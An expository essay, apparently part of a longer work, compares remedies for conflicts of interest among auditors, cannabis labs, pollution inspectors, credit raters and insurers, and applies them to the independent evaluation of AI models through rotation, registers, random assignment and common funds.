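A company can rotate auditors by hiring a new audit firm or by keeping the firm and changing the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. A new partner has no friendship with the client's managers to protect, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the fee. A new firm has no past relationship with the client, which also means it knows less about the business.

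The European Union requires both kinds of rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers. The United States requires only partners to change.

| Rule | Who must change | Longest term | Minimum time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, firms | The audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 after a public tender and 24 with a joint audit, where the country allows it | 4 years |
| European Union, partners | The key partners on the audit | 7 years | 3 years |
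| United States, senior partners | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States, other partners | Others with major responsibility for the audit | 7 years | 2 years |

European countries can shorten these terms or allow the extensions, and Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 13 different firm-rotation regimes across 30 countries.

American accountants introduced partner rotation in the 1970s, with a seven-year limit. After Enron collapsed, Congress cut the limit to five years, and the stock-market regulator, the SEC, wrote the detailed rules. The SEC first proposed to cover nearly every partner on an audit, but one commenter warned that a single multinational client would then have to change 181 partners in 88 countries. The final rules cover fewer people and exempt specialists, who may be hard to replace.

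In 2011, the board that oversees American audit firms asked for comments on compulsory firm rotation (PCAOB, 2011). Its chairman, James Doty, spoke of the "fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". The board received more than 684 letters, about a quarter of them from chief financial officers, according to the magazine CFO. Most opposed the idea. New York's society of accountants argued that the board had not shown that a lack of independence caused bad audits, and that companies in specialised industries might struggle to find a second competent firm. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid compulsory rotation, and the following February Doty said the board was no longer working on the idea, as reported in NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation*.

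Many of the opponents had a financial interest, since audit firms would have had to give up clients and companies would have had to pay for the changeover. But researchers can test the opponents' argument about lost knowledge.

### Audit quality after a change

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, followed more than 3,300 clients of six large American audit firms from 2008 to 2014. Using confidential PCAOB data, they identified 3,852 changes of partner and 431 changes of firm. They compared each client with itself over time and judged audits by signs such as later corrections to the accounts and faults that inspectors found.

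On average, audits did not get worse as a partner's term went on, and they improved little when a new partner took over. New partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year, although the fee fell. The extra work may have made up for what the new partner didn't know.

The study cannot show what would happen without partner rotation, because all the partners in it faced a five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline.

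Changing audit firms had larger effects, both good and bad. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, which suggests that they noticed problems their predecessors had missed. Inspectors were also more likely to find faults in the new firms' audits, probably because those firms were still learning about the client. However, American companies change firms by choice, sometimes because they are in trouble or in a dispute with their auditor, so compulsory changes might have different effects.

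European data include changes of audit firm that were required by law. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) studied 6,103 annual observations of companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. Auditors there must publish a list of the matters that needed most of their attention. A new firm changed the list considerably, whether or not the law had forced the change, while a new partner changed it very little. The effect lasted only for the year of the change.

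A different list isn't necessarily better, since a new firm may look at new things and overlook old ones that mattered. Federsel also cites a study of Italy, where audit firm rotation has been compulsory since 1975, which found that audits improved only after a change of partner.

The wider literature is just as divided. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) classified 128 studies and found 43 favourable to rotation, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, and many looked at how long auditors had worked for their clients instead of at rotation itself. A client may keep its auditor for 20 years because the auditor is good or because it is lenient, so such studies are weak evidence of what compulsory rotation would do. Only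 12 of the 128 studies were mainly about auditors' independence, which rotation is supposed to protect.

Changing the firm probably brings a fresher view and more beginner's mistakes than changing only the partner.

### The next client still chooses

Rotation limits how much an auditor can earn by pleasing one client. The auditor in the earlier example made $500,000 in profit a year, and a clean report raised its chance of another five years' work from 50% to 90%, so leniency was worth $1 million. If a law limited each auditor to three years with a client and those chances stayed the same, leniency would be worth $400,000 after the first audit, $200,000 after the second and nothing after the third, when the auditor would have to leave.

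A fixed term that the client couldn't cut short would remove even those amounts, because the client could no longer punish a critical report by leaving. The European rule provides little of this protection. It sets a maximum of ten years, but the minimum is only one year unless a country chooses a longer one.

Even with a fixed term, the auditor will eventually need a new client, and that client will also choose its auditor. In this example, a three-year contract is worth $1.5 million in profit. If a reputation for leniency raises the auditor's chance of winning one by 40 percentage points, leniency is worth $600,000 even in the last year of the old contract. With the same $5 million penalty as before, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of detection were above 12%.

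European law leaves this incentive in place. A large company that changes auditors must invite bids, judge them by criteria set in advance, and be able to show the regulator that the process was fair. But the company designs the process and writes the criteria, so it could favour a lenient firm by giving marks for a "constructive working relationship".

Rotation could make the problem worse by forcing testers to look for new customers more often. Among New York's emissions-testing stations, the newest, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to nearby competition. Drivers could already change stations whenever they liked, and forcing them to change would not have made the stations stricter.

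Supporters of rotation reply, with good reason, that the next auditor will see the last one's work. Florio notes that an outgoing firm may work harder in its final year for this reason. European law helps by requiring the outgoing firm to give its successor access to the earlier reports it made to the client's audit committee. In the inflation condition, a successor's review raises p, the chance that someone catches a lenient tester. But a successor that also wants to be known as easy to work with may say nothing about the mistakes it finds.

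### Rotating AI evaluators

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work inside AI companies could rotate between reviews, to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture. They also warn that each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems, and that rotation works only if there are enough evaluators.

Frequent rotation reduces the time available for testing because each new evaluator must first learn the developer's systems. If that took three months, changing evaluators every year would use up a quarter of the evaluation time, while changing every three years would use up a twelfth. A new evaluator might well have missed the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

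A shortage of evaluators makes firm rotation harder still. If a developer had to stop using SecureBio after three years, it might not find another outside group with the same skill in biological risks. It might then hire a weaker one and get a more reassuring report, even if no one intended this. There are also few large developers, so an evaluator that had to leave one would have to seek work from a handful of others, all of which could read its past reports.

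Rotating an evaluator's staff would cost less than rotating the evaluator. For example, METR could replace the leader of its team at Anthropic every year or two and have the new leader work alongside the old one for a few months. Gipper and colleagues found signs that audit firms already arrange this kind of overlap for their largest clients, because the new partner's hours did not jump in the first year as they did for other clients. The American exemption for specialists would also suit AI, because an evaluator may have only one or two people who can test for a particular danger. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

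Changing the team leader would make friendships with the developer's staff less of a problem, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for money and access. For evaluators that cannot change leaders, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other staff who don't work at the developer should review the findings from time to time. This is cheap and needs no new law. But it would be a weak check on a small evaluator, because the reviewers would also lose their jobs if a major client left.

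Rotation suits compliance audits better than tests of models. Many firms could learn to check whether a developer has followed its written rules, and the checks are similar from one company to the next. Illinois could limit auditors to a few years with each developer once enough firms have entered the market.

### One sample, one laboratory

Massachusetts used to let cannabis growers split the required tests among several laboratories, so a grower could get its THC result from one and its mould result from another. Geneive Hall, who managed testing for the state's Cannabis Control Commission, told commissioners that companies could send one product to several laboratories and then "cherry pick" the best certificates, according to Talking Joints Memo's *Regulators Want To Address "Lab Shopping." Are They Taking The Right Actions?*.

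In late 2024, the Massachusetts cannabis commission voted 3–0 to require growers to send each sample to a single laboratory for all its compliance tests, starting on 1 April 2025. According to Green Market Report's *Massachusetts regulators order single-lab testing to combat cannabis lab shopping*, a laboratory that cannot do one of the tests may pass it to another with the commission's approval, but only to one other laboratory at a time. The final certificate must include every result.

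The order stops a grower from combining the most favourable parts of several certificates. A grower that wants a high THC figure and a pass for mould now has to find one laboratory that will give it both.

But several laboratory owners, including Christopher Hudalla of ProVerde Laboratories, said the commission had misunderstood the problem. Michael Kahn, who runs MCR Labs, said the state's own data show that growers choose the laboratory that gives the most favourable results. His brother Yasha, whose analyses of other states' results appear earlier, said that growers rarely send one product to several laboratories, and that those who do then keep using the one that gives the best numbers.

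These critics compete with the laboratories they accuse, but a simple calculation supports them. A grower that needs 20% THC and has the batch with 19% would pass about 67% of the time by choosing the best of three honest tests. It would pass about 84% of the time with one test at a laboratory that reads 3 points too high. In Washington, the median results of the highest- and lowest-reading laboratories differed by more than 5 points, so a bias of 3 points is plausible.

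Growers can also still find a lenient laboratory under the order. Megan Dobro of SafeTiva Labs explained in Talking Joints Memo's *To Thwart "Lab Shopping," Regulators Announce "One Sample, One CoA" Policy* (a CoA is a certificate of analysis) that they can send research samples, which don't count towards compliance, to any number of laboratories. Dobro supported the order but called it a small step, because growers will keep shopping around for laboratories as long as results vary widely between them.

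Nor would the order have prevented Assured from replacing failed mould results with retests, since it did so within one laboratory.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the order has reduced lab shopping. Its effect will be hard to isolate because, three months after the order began, the commission suspended Assured, which had been testing more than a third of the state's samples. A rise in the failure rate since then could be due to the order or the suspension.

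The order may be most useful as a source of data. Dobro pointed out that having one complete certificate for each sample makes it easier to find laboratories with unusual results. Under the old system, laboratories entered zeros for tests they had not done, and analysts had to remove those zeros. The commission also said it would start publishing THC results, which would let outsiders look for the jumps at round numbers that Zoorob and Kahn found elsewhere.

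A similar rule for AI would allow a developer only one outside evaluator for each model. This would stop the developer from ordering three reports and publishing the most favourable, but it would also deprive the public of second opinions, which can reveal dangers that the first evaluator missed. Evaluators specialise more than cannabis laboratories do, so one organisation could rarely cover biology, hacking and deception equally well. It would be better to let developers commission as many evaluations as they like and make sure the public knows about all of them.

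### Registering evaluations in advance

A register would list every outside evaluation before it starts. Each entry would name the developer, the evaluator and the model version, and describe what the evaluator plans to measure. Afterward, the evaluator would add the report or an explanation of why there isn't one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that runs three studies of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. Readers can't correct for the missing studies if they don't know about them. A register of tests would show them whether a clean report was the only one or the most favourable of three. It would also help an honest developer that had ordered one evaluation and published it, because readers would no longer suspect it of hiding others. Developers might often publish the registered results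 without any further rule, because readers would take silence as bad news, as investors do in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

Medicine offers some evidence that registers work. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared published studies with 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared successful, but the agency judged only 51% successful. Of the 36 trials that the agency considered negative or doubtful, 22 were never published in a journal and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. The missing trials could be counted only because the agency had records of them. But registration had not made the companies publish, so a register also needs a rule on publication.

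*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when the public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Researchers who had to name their main outcome in advance could no longer search through many outcomes for one that looked good. Ordinary medical care also improved over those years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

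Several proposals set out what AI evaluators should register. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends recording the types of harm, the rate of harmful behaviour the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public plan, including the rules for choosing and excluding tasks, before anyone builds the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

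The detectable rate matters because a short test can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, an evaluator needs about 300 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 50 attempts, the chance is about 40%. An evaluator that registered 300 attempts but ran only 50 would have to explain why. Today, a reader might see only the statement that the tests found no problem.

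The rules for scoring matter too, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A registered plan would stop an evaluator from waiting for the results and then choosing the rule that suited its client. The evaluator could still add other calculations if it labelled them as additions. Evaluators need that freedom because models often behave in ways nobody planned for.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because developers don't want competitors to know that they have a new model ready for testing. METR's strictest confidentiality rules cover even the developer's name. The register could keep an entry sealed until the model is released or a fixed period, perhaps six months, has passed, whichever comes first. The time limit matters because developers use some models internally without ever releasing them. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, a contract under which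 the developer could block an evaluator's findings but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the work. They warn that the mere fact that a review took place may falsely reassure people, so a register should clearly mark any evaluation whose results are missing.

A developer could also avoid the register by calling its first round of testing a trial run. Growers in Massachusetts have the same freedom with their research samples. The safest rule would require both the developer and the evaluator to report any outside test of a model's dangers or safeguards, paid or unpaid. A developer runs too many tests of its own to register them all, but it could register those it intends to cite as evidence of safety.

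Someone would have to enforce registration. In medicine, much of the enforcement came from the editors of leading journals, who began to refuse unregistered trials in 2005. AI developers publish their own system cards, so enforcement would have to come from the law or from evaluators acting together. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum could agree to take only registered work, though a developer could then turn to an evaluator outside the group. A law could forbid developers to cite an unregistered evaluation as evidence of safety. The burden would be small, since the 75 system cards in the funding study cited only about 166 outside evaluations in total.

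A register would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, or an evaluator from registering an easy test and running it as planned. It would make both easier to notice, because outsiders could compare different evaluators' plans and results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes that no reform of method resolves the conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should judge whether a test was strong enough to support the developer's claim.

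## Random assignment and payment by someone other than the developer

A developer cannot pick a lenient evaluator if someone else makes the choice. The best evidence on this remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. American senators proposed a similar system for credit ratings after the financial crisis, and several writers now want one for AI.

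### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and factories all told them before the experiment that audit reports were unreliable. This was despite rules that required auditors to requalify every two years, let the regulator disqualify any that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the work at a textile plant should have cost about 40,000.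 Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A randomly chosen 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the plants had to accept them. A central pool raised for the study paid each of these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit.

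The researchers also arranged back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit plants of this kind, made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this might happen, but in the first year they faced no stated penalty for a bad result.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000 rupees, so the bonus did not raise the cost of the scheme.

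Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors had not been warned, so the results show how the ordinary system worked.

| Auditors' readings compared with back-checks | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 standard deviations too low |
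| Excess share of readings reported as within the legal limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Excess share reported just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |

The errors in the ordinary system were large. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so an error of 0.30 standard deviations would be about twice the legal limit of 30. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, much as some cannabis laboratories' results cluster just above 20% THC.

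The reformed scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned them than when the plant hired them. The scheme therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones.

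### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed scheme. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator penalized large violations far more often than small ones. It rarely threatened closure or cut off the electricity when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

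This result is less certain than the finding about honesty. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from chance. They thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

In a second trial run at the same time, the researchers raised government inspections from about two to about four a year. Their policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. That is close to the capped estimate for the audit reform, so the two trials do not clearly show which approach reduces pollution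 more.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together because there were too few plants to test them separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether random assignment alone would have made the auditors honest.

The researchers found that reported pollution in the reformed scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, after adjustment for the trend in each group. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But everyone in the scheme became eligible for it at once, so something else that changed at the new year could have caused the jump.

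The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants in the comparison group, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings too. Higher income alone does not explain the improvement well, because firms that worked in both groups had the extra money whichever plant they were visiting but reported more honestly only at the plants assigned to them.

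Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the scheme depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples, an assigned auditor would have reason to make up the numbers. And if nobody checked the work, a well-paid auditor could pocket the money or share it with the plant. The experiment did not test this economic reasoning, but it is a good reason to be wary of AI proposals that adopt only one part of the scheme.

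Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300. They warn that the effect might have faded after two years, for example if the back-checkers had started to collude with the auditors.

Several things made the reform easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI. Pollution, like THC, is a physical quantity that someone else can remeasure. There were 42 audit firms in the first year, and more volunteered than the researchers needed. The state could close a plant that refused an audit, although about 30% of plants in both groups still submitted no report in a typical year.

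### The American plan to assign credit raters

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64–35 to stop banks from choosing who rated their most complex securities, HousingWire reported. The plan, proposed by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker, covered structured finance products, which bundle mortgages or other loans. Inflated ratings of these products had contributed to the financial crisis.

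A new board would have chosen which credit rating agency gave each product its first rating. International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters* describes a board with at least four investors and at least one member each from the issuers, the rating agencies and outside the industry. The board would have considered assigning agencies by lottery or rotation, and issuers could not have requested a particular agency, according to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*.

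Agencies would have set their own fees, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have checked that these were reasonable, and the board would have assessed each agency's accuracy every year (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). Franken wanted the more accurate agencies to receive more work over time. In a speech recorded in the Congressional Record's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), he said this would help smaller agencies compete with Moody's, S&P and Fitch, which issued about 91% of ratings for these products.

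The plan left issuers free to buy more ratings from agencies of their choice, so some shopping for ratings could have continued, but investors would always have seen one rating from an agency the issuer had not picked. The yearly assessment would have been a weaker check than Gujarat's back-checks, because a bad rating can go unnoticed for years.

Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, attributes the plan's removal from the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, to an outcry from the rating industry. Congress instead ordered the SEC to study the idea and then to establish an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2014), in the US Code, required the SEC to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one, but the quoted phrase let the SEC decide whether a rule was needed at all.

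The SEC published its study in December 2012, five months after the deadline. According to the law firm Orrick, the study set out the costs and benefits of three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing programme that encouraged ratings nobody had paid for, or finding other ways to pay agencies. The SEC did not choose among them and recommended a roundtable as the next step. Franken pointed out that the existing programme had produced only one or two ratings by then.

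At the roundtable in May 2013, S&P's representative said that government assignment could create uncertainty and slow markets. An executive from a smaller agency supported a rotating system. The American Securitization Forum, which also opposed the plan, complained that a government board would replace the agencies' independent judgement. CEPR (2013), which supported the plan, replied that the government already decided which agencies' ratings were acceptable.

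Two months later, Franken complained to the Senate that the SEC had still not proposed meaningful reform. In 2015, Dyess still described the board as hypothetical.

The loudest opponents of assignment stood to lose business, but assignment also has real problems. Congress asked the SEC to consider whether it was constitutional and whether it would create moral hazard, since investors might think the government backed an assigned rating. Dyess expected the board to be hard to set up and to create new conflicts of interest, but still thought it was the best option available.

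The public could likewise mistake a report by a government-chosen AI evaluator for official approval of the model. If legislators who want evaluators to be assigned leave that decision to an agency, as the Dodd-Frank Act did, the companies that oppose assignment will have years to argue for delay.

### Proposals for a common fund

A common fund would collect money from all developers and select and pay the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would rotate evaluators after they had worked with one company for a set period.

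Five such companies would contribute between $50 million and $250 million, still less than Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation each year.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it. Companies could set this up quickly because it needs no new law, but they could also withdraw from it. If five companies paid equal shares and one left after a critical report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator.

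Kalkar and colleagues want contributions to be compulsory. They point to the fees that American companies must pay to support the board that oversees auditors, and the fees that drug companies pay toward the government's review of new medicines. AI developers would pay in advance, and the amount would depend on how many models they had and how hard those models were to assess. In time, businesses that use AI would also contribute.

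Under this design, an oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified and review the quality of their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. It wouldn't see the findings, because it would need to know only whether the evaluator had completed each stage of the work.

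Most of the money would pay for evaluations, but the administrator would keep some in reserve for retests and incident investigations. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that spending. Other accounts would cover public reports, administration, and grants for new evaluators and shared methods.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan, rather than being chosen by a simple lottery. A committee would reject bidders that lacked the necessary skill, staff or security before comparing prices. If several were suitable, the administrator would rotate the work among them or hold a further competition. The developer could object to the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not name a replacement.

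Evaluators' pay would not depend on a favourable result or rise with the number of failures they found. The bonus in Gujarat, by contrast, rewarded agreement with a second measurement. Such a bonus would be risky in AI testing as long as the second evaluator might be wrong. Evaluators could learn to report what they expected others to report.

### One draw from start to finish

Suppose a law required a developer to have its new model tested for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a common fund had to find the evaluator. This example uses invented numbers and combines Gujarat's lottery with some of the safeguards Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

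The fund starts with a pool of twelve licensed evaluators, five of which are qualified in biology. It removes two of those five for conflicts of interest, which leaves three. One of the two sells consulting services to the developer, and the other has just hired its chief biologist from the developer's staff.

The fund sets the fee and the minimum hours before the draw so that evaluators cannot compete by offering a quick, cheap test. It estimates 2,000 hours of work at $200 an hour, plus $100,000 for computing and laboratory work, for a total of $500,000.

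The fund publishes the list of eligible evaluators and draws one using a number that nobody involved controls, such as the result of a state lottery. This stops an official from quietly redrawing until a preferred evaluator is chosen. The developer has a week to object on the grounds that Kalkar and colleagues allow. If an objection succeeds, the fund draws again from the other two evaluators.

The chosen evaluator registers its plan, tests the model, and sends its report to the developer and the oversight body at the same time. The fund pays for each completed stage regardless of the report's conclusions.

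Finally, the fund selects one evaluation in five for a back-check, in which a second evaluator repeats part of the work on the same version of the model without seeing the first result. If the results differ, a panel examines the prompts, records and scoring, because both evaluators may have been honest. An evaluator that repeatedly misses what others find, or that departs from its plan without a good reason, loses its place in the pool.

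In the earlier example of an auditor hoping to be rehired, a lenient report was worth an extra $1 million in expected profit. This system removes that gain because the auditor's chance of being drawn again doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. The developer could still secretly offer a reward, such as a future consulting contract. If back-checks exposed half of the false reports they covered, the chance of getting caught would be 10%. With a penalty of $5 million, a bribe would have to be worth more than $500,000 to tempt the auditor. A large AI company could easily afford that, so the fund would still need to ban auditors from consulting for developers and require a cooling-off period before they take jobs with them.

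A lottery also doesn't improve the evaluators in the pool. Suppose two of the three would miss a danger 30% of the time and the third would miss it 60% of the time. A developer looking for a clean report would choose the third. A lottery would reduce the average chance of a miss from 60% to 40%, but a fund that knew which evaluators were better could reduce it to 30%. This is the main argument for choosing evaluators on merit, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, at least once there is enough evidence to judge merit.

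### Too few evaluators, and too few with the right skills

Random assignment offers weak protection when there are only three evaluators to draw from, and some fields may have only one or two. If there are only two, each will back-check the other, and both may be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment. In Gujarat, colleges that did not compete with the auditors did the back-checks, which avoided this problem. For AI, a government institute such as Britain's AISI could do them if it stayed out of the pool of evaluators.

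More money would help a fund recruit qualified evaluators, but it could not produce experienced biosecurity researchers within a year or two. Gujarat's auditors, who were eager to join a scheme that paid nearly twice the usual price, already had the qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting the fund train newcomers and hire groups of specialists under one lead organisation responsible for the result. A new evaluator could also work alongside an established one before entering the draw alone.

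Because evaluators specialise, the fund should pick them at random from a separate pool for each kind of test. An evaluator randomly assigned to a test outside its expertise could produce a reassuring report just as easily as one deliberately chosen for its lack of expertise. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators only for particular kinds of work.

Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to get to know a client, as in financial auditing. For evaluators embedded in an AI company, the fund could assign evaluators at random every three years and forbid the developer from ending an assignment early. A short test of a single model would not need such a commitment.

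Security is another bottleneck, because some tests involve weapons information that evaluators need a government clearance to see, and unreleased models are valuable to thieves. If the fund vetted evaluators only after drawing them, a model might be on sale before testing began. It would be better to vet everyone in the pool in advance and pay for secure facilities that small evaluators could share.

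Someone other than the developer should decide which evaluators are secure enough. Otherwise the developer could reject every strict evaluator on security grounds and regain the choice the draw was meant to remove. Kalkar and colleagues propose an independent arbitration authority to settle disputes over access. The law would also have to guarantee the same access for any evaluator drawn, since a developer could respond slowly to one it didn't want or give it a poorer version of the model.

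### Capture of the fund

A fund would free evaluators from depending on any one developer, but they would all depend on the fund instead. If developers gained influence over it, they could weaken every evaluation at once.

Even a legally secure fund can leave a board dependent on the company it oversees if the money can run out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the first six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta cannot take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on the company for more. Compulsory fees would remove this weakness, though developers could still lobby legislators to cut the fees or press for sympathetic people to be appointed to the fund, as the rating industry lobbied against Franken's board.

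Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a public body approve the fund's budget, that an outside auditor check its accounts every year, and that members of the committee assigning the work serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts. A committee that chooses on merit has more power to abuse than one that runs a lottery. It could favour evaluators who cause little trouble and justify each choice by citing experience or price. In a public lottery, a captured official could not choose which evaluator a developer gets, but could still let weak evaluators into the pool.

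One compromise would be to admit evaluators to the pool on merit and then assign each job at random. The fund would lose some accuracy by not always choosing the best evaluator, but outsiders could check the draw and compare the entry standards with the results of back-checks. The loss would probably be small for now, because evaluators' records are too short for anyone to rank them with much confidence.

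Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design do not exist. The plan would need a licensing body, a fund, certifiers for individual evaluators and institutions to validate the tests. A government could start with less by collecting a fee from the few largest developers and having an existing agency assign evaluators at random for one kind of test.

### Making insurers bear the risk

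AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance and having the insurer assess how dangerous their models are. The insurer would have to pay for harm it failed to foresee, so it would have its own reason to assess the models accurately.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and believes there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. Its expected cost is $5 million a year. If the true chance is 3%, the expected cost is $15 million, and an insurer that set its premium by the lower figure would lose about $10 million a year on average. It would have good reason to pay $1 million for an evaluation that revealed the mistake. A verifier paid by the developer would not suffer a comparable loss from such a mistake unless someone discovered it.

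Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers have often made new technologies safer by inspecting their clients, setting conditions and funding research. Trout cites nuclear power, where insurers estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. The insurers' figure proved roughly right. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but completed the research before joining it.

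Insurers are moving away from covering AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers often cannot tell which models a client uses or whether the client's safeguards exist. One faulty model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, so insurers could not spread the risk across unrelated clients as they usually do.

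The worst AI disasters may be too large to insure. OpenAI can reportedly obtain only about $300 million of cover. Trout cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, and a $300 million policy would have covered less than 0.002% of that. Once a loss exceeds the policy's limit, the insurer pays the same whether the loss is $1 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but much less reason to look for the rare dangers that most worry AI evaluators.

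CSIS proposes that the federal government cover catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can bear, as it does for nuclear accidents. This would make insurance easier to obtain, but insurers would have no money at stake in the losses the government covered. The government would have to require strict evaluations in return for its guarantee and again decide who carried them out.

Competition is a further problem because developers would still choose their insurer. Trout expects competition to encourage safety, since an insurer that reduces its clients' risks can charge them less. But an insurer can also win clients by asking fewer questions. Careless pricing soon leads to losses in car insurance, but an insurer that underprices a once-in-a-century catastrophe may collect premiums for decades before anyone notices, and the managers who sold the policies may have retired by then.

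Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce their clients' liability than to reduce harm. Trout describes cases in which insurers' lawyers kept outside investigators from telling a company what they had learned about a cyberattack on it, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout answers, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Trout agrees that insurance would need help from the law, including clearer liability and rules on disclosure.

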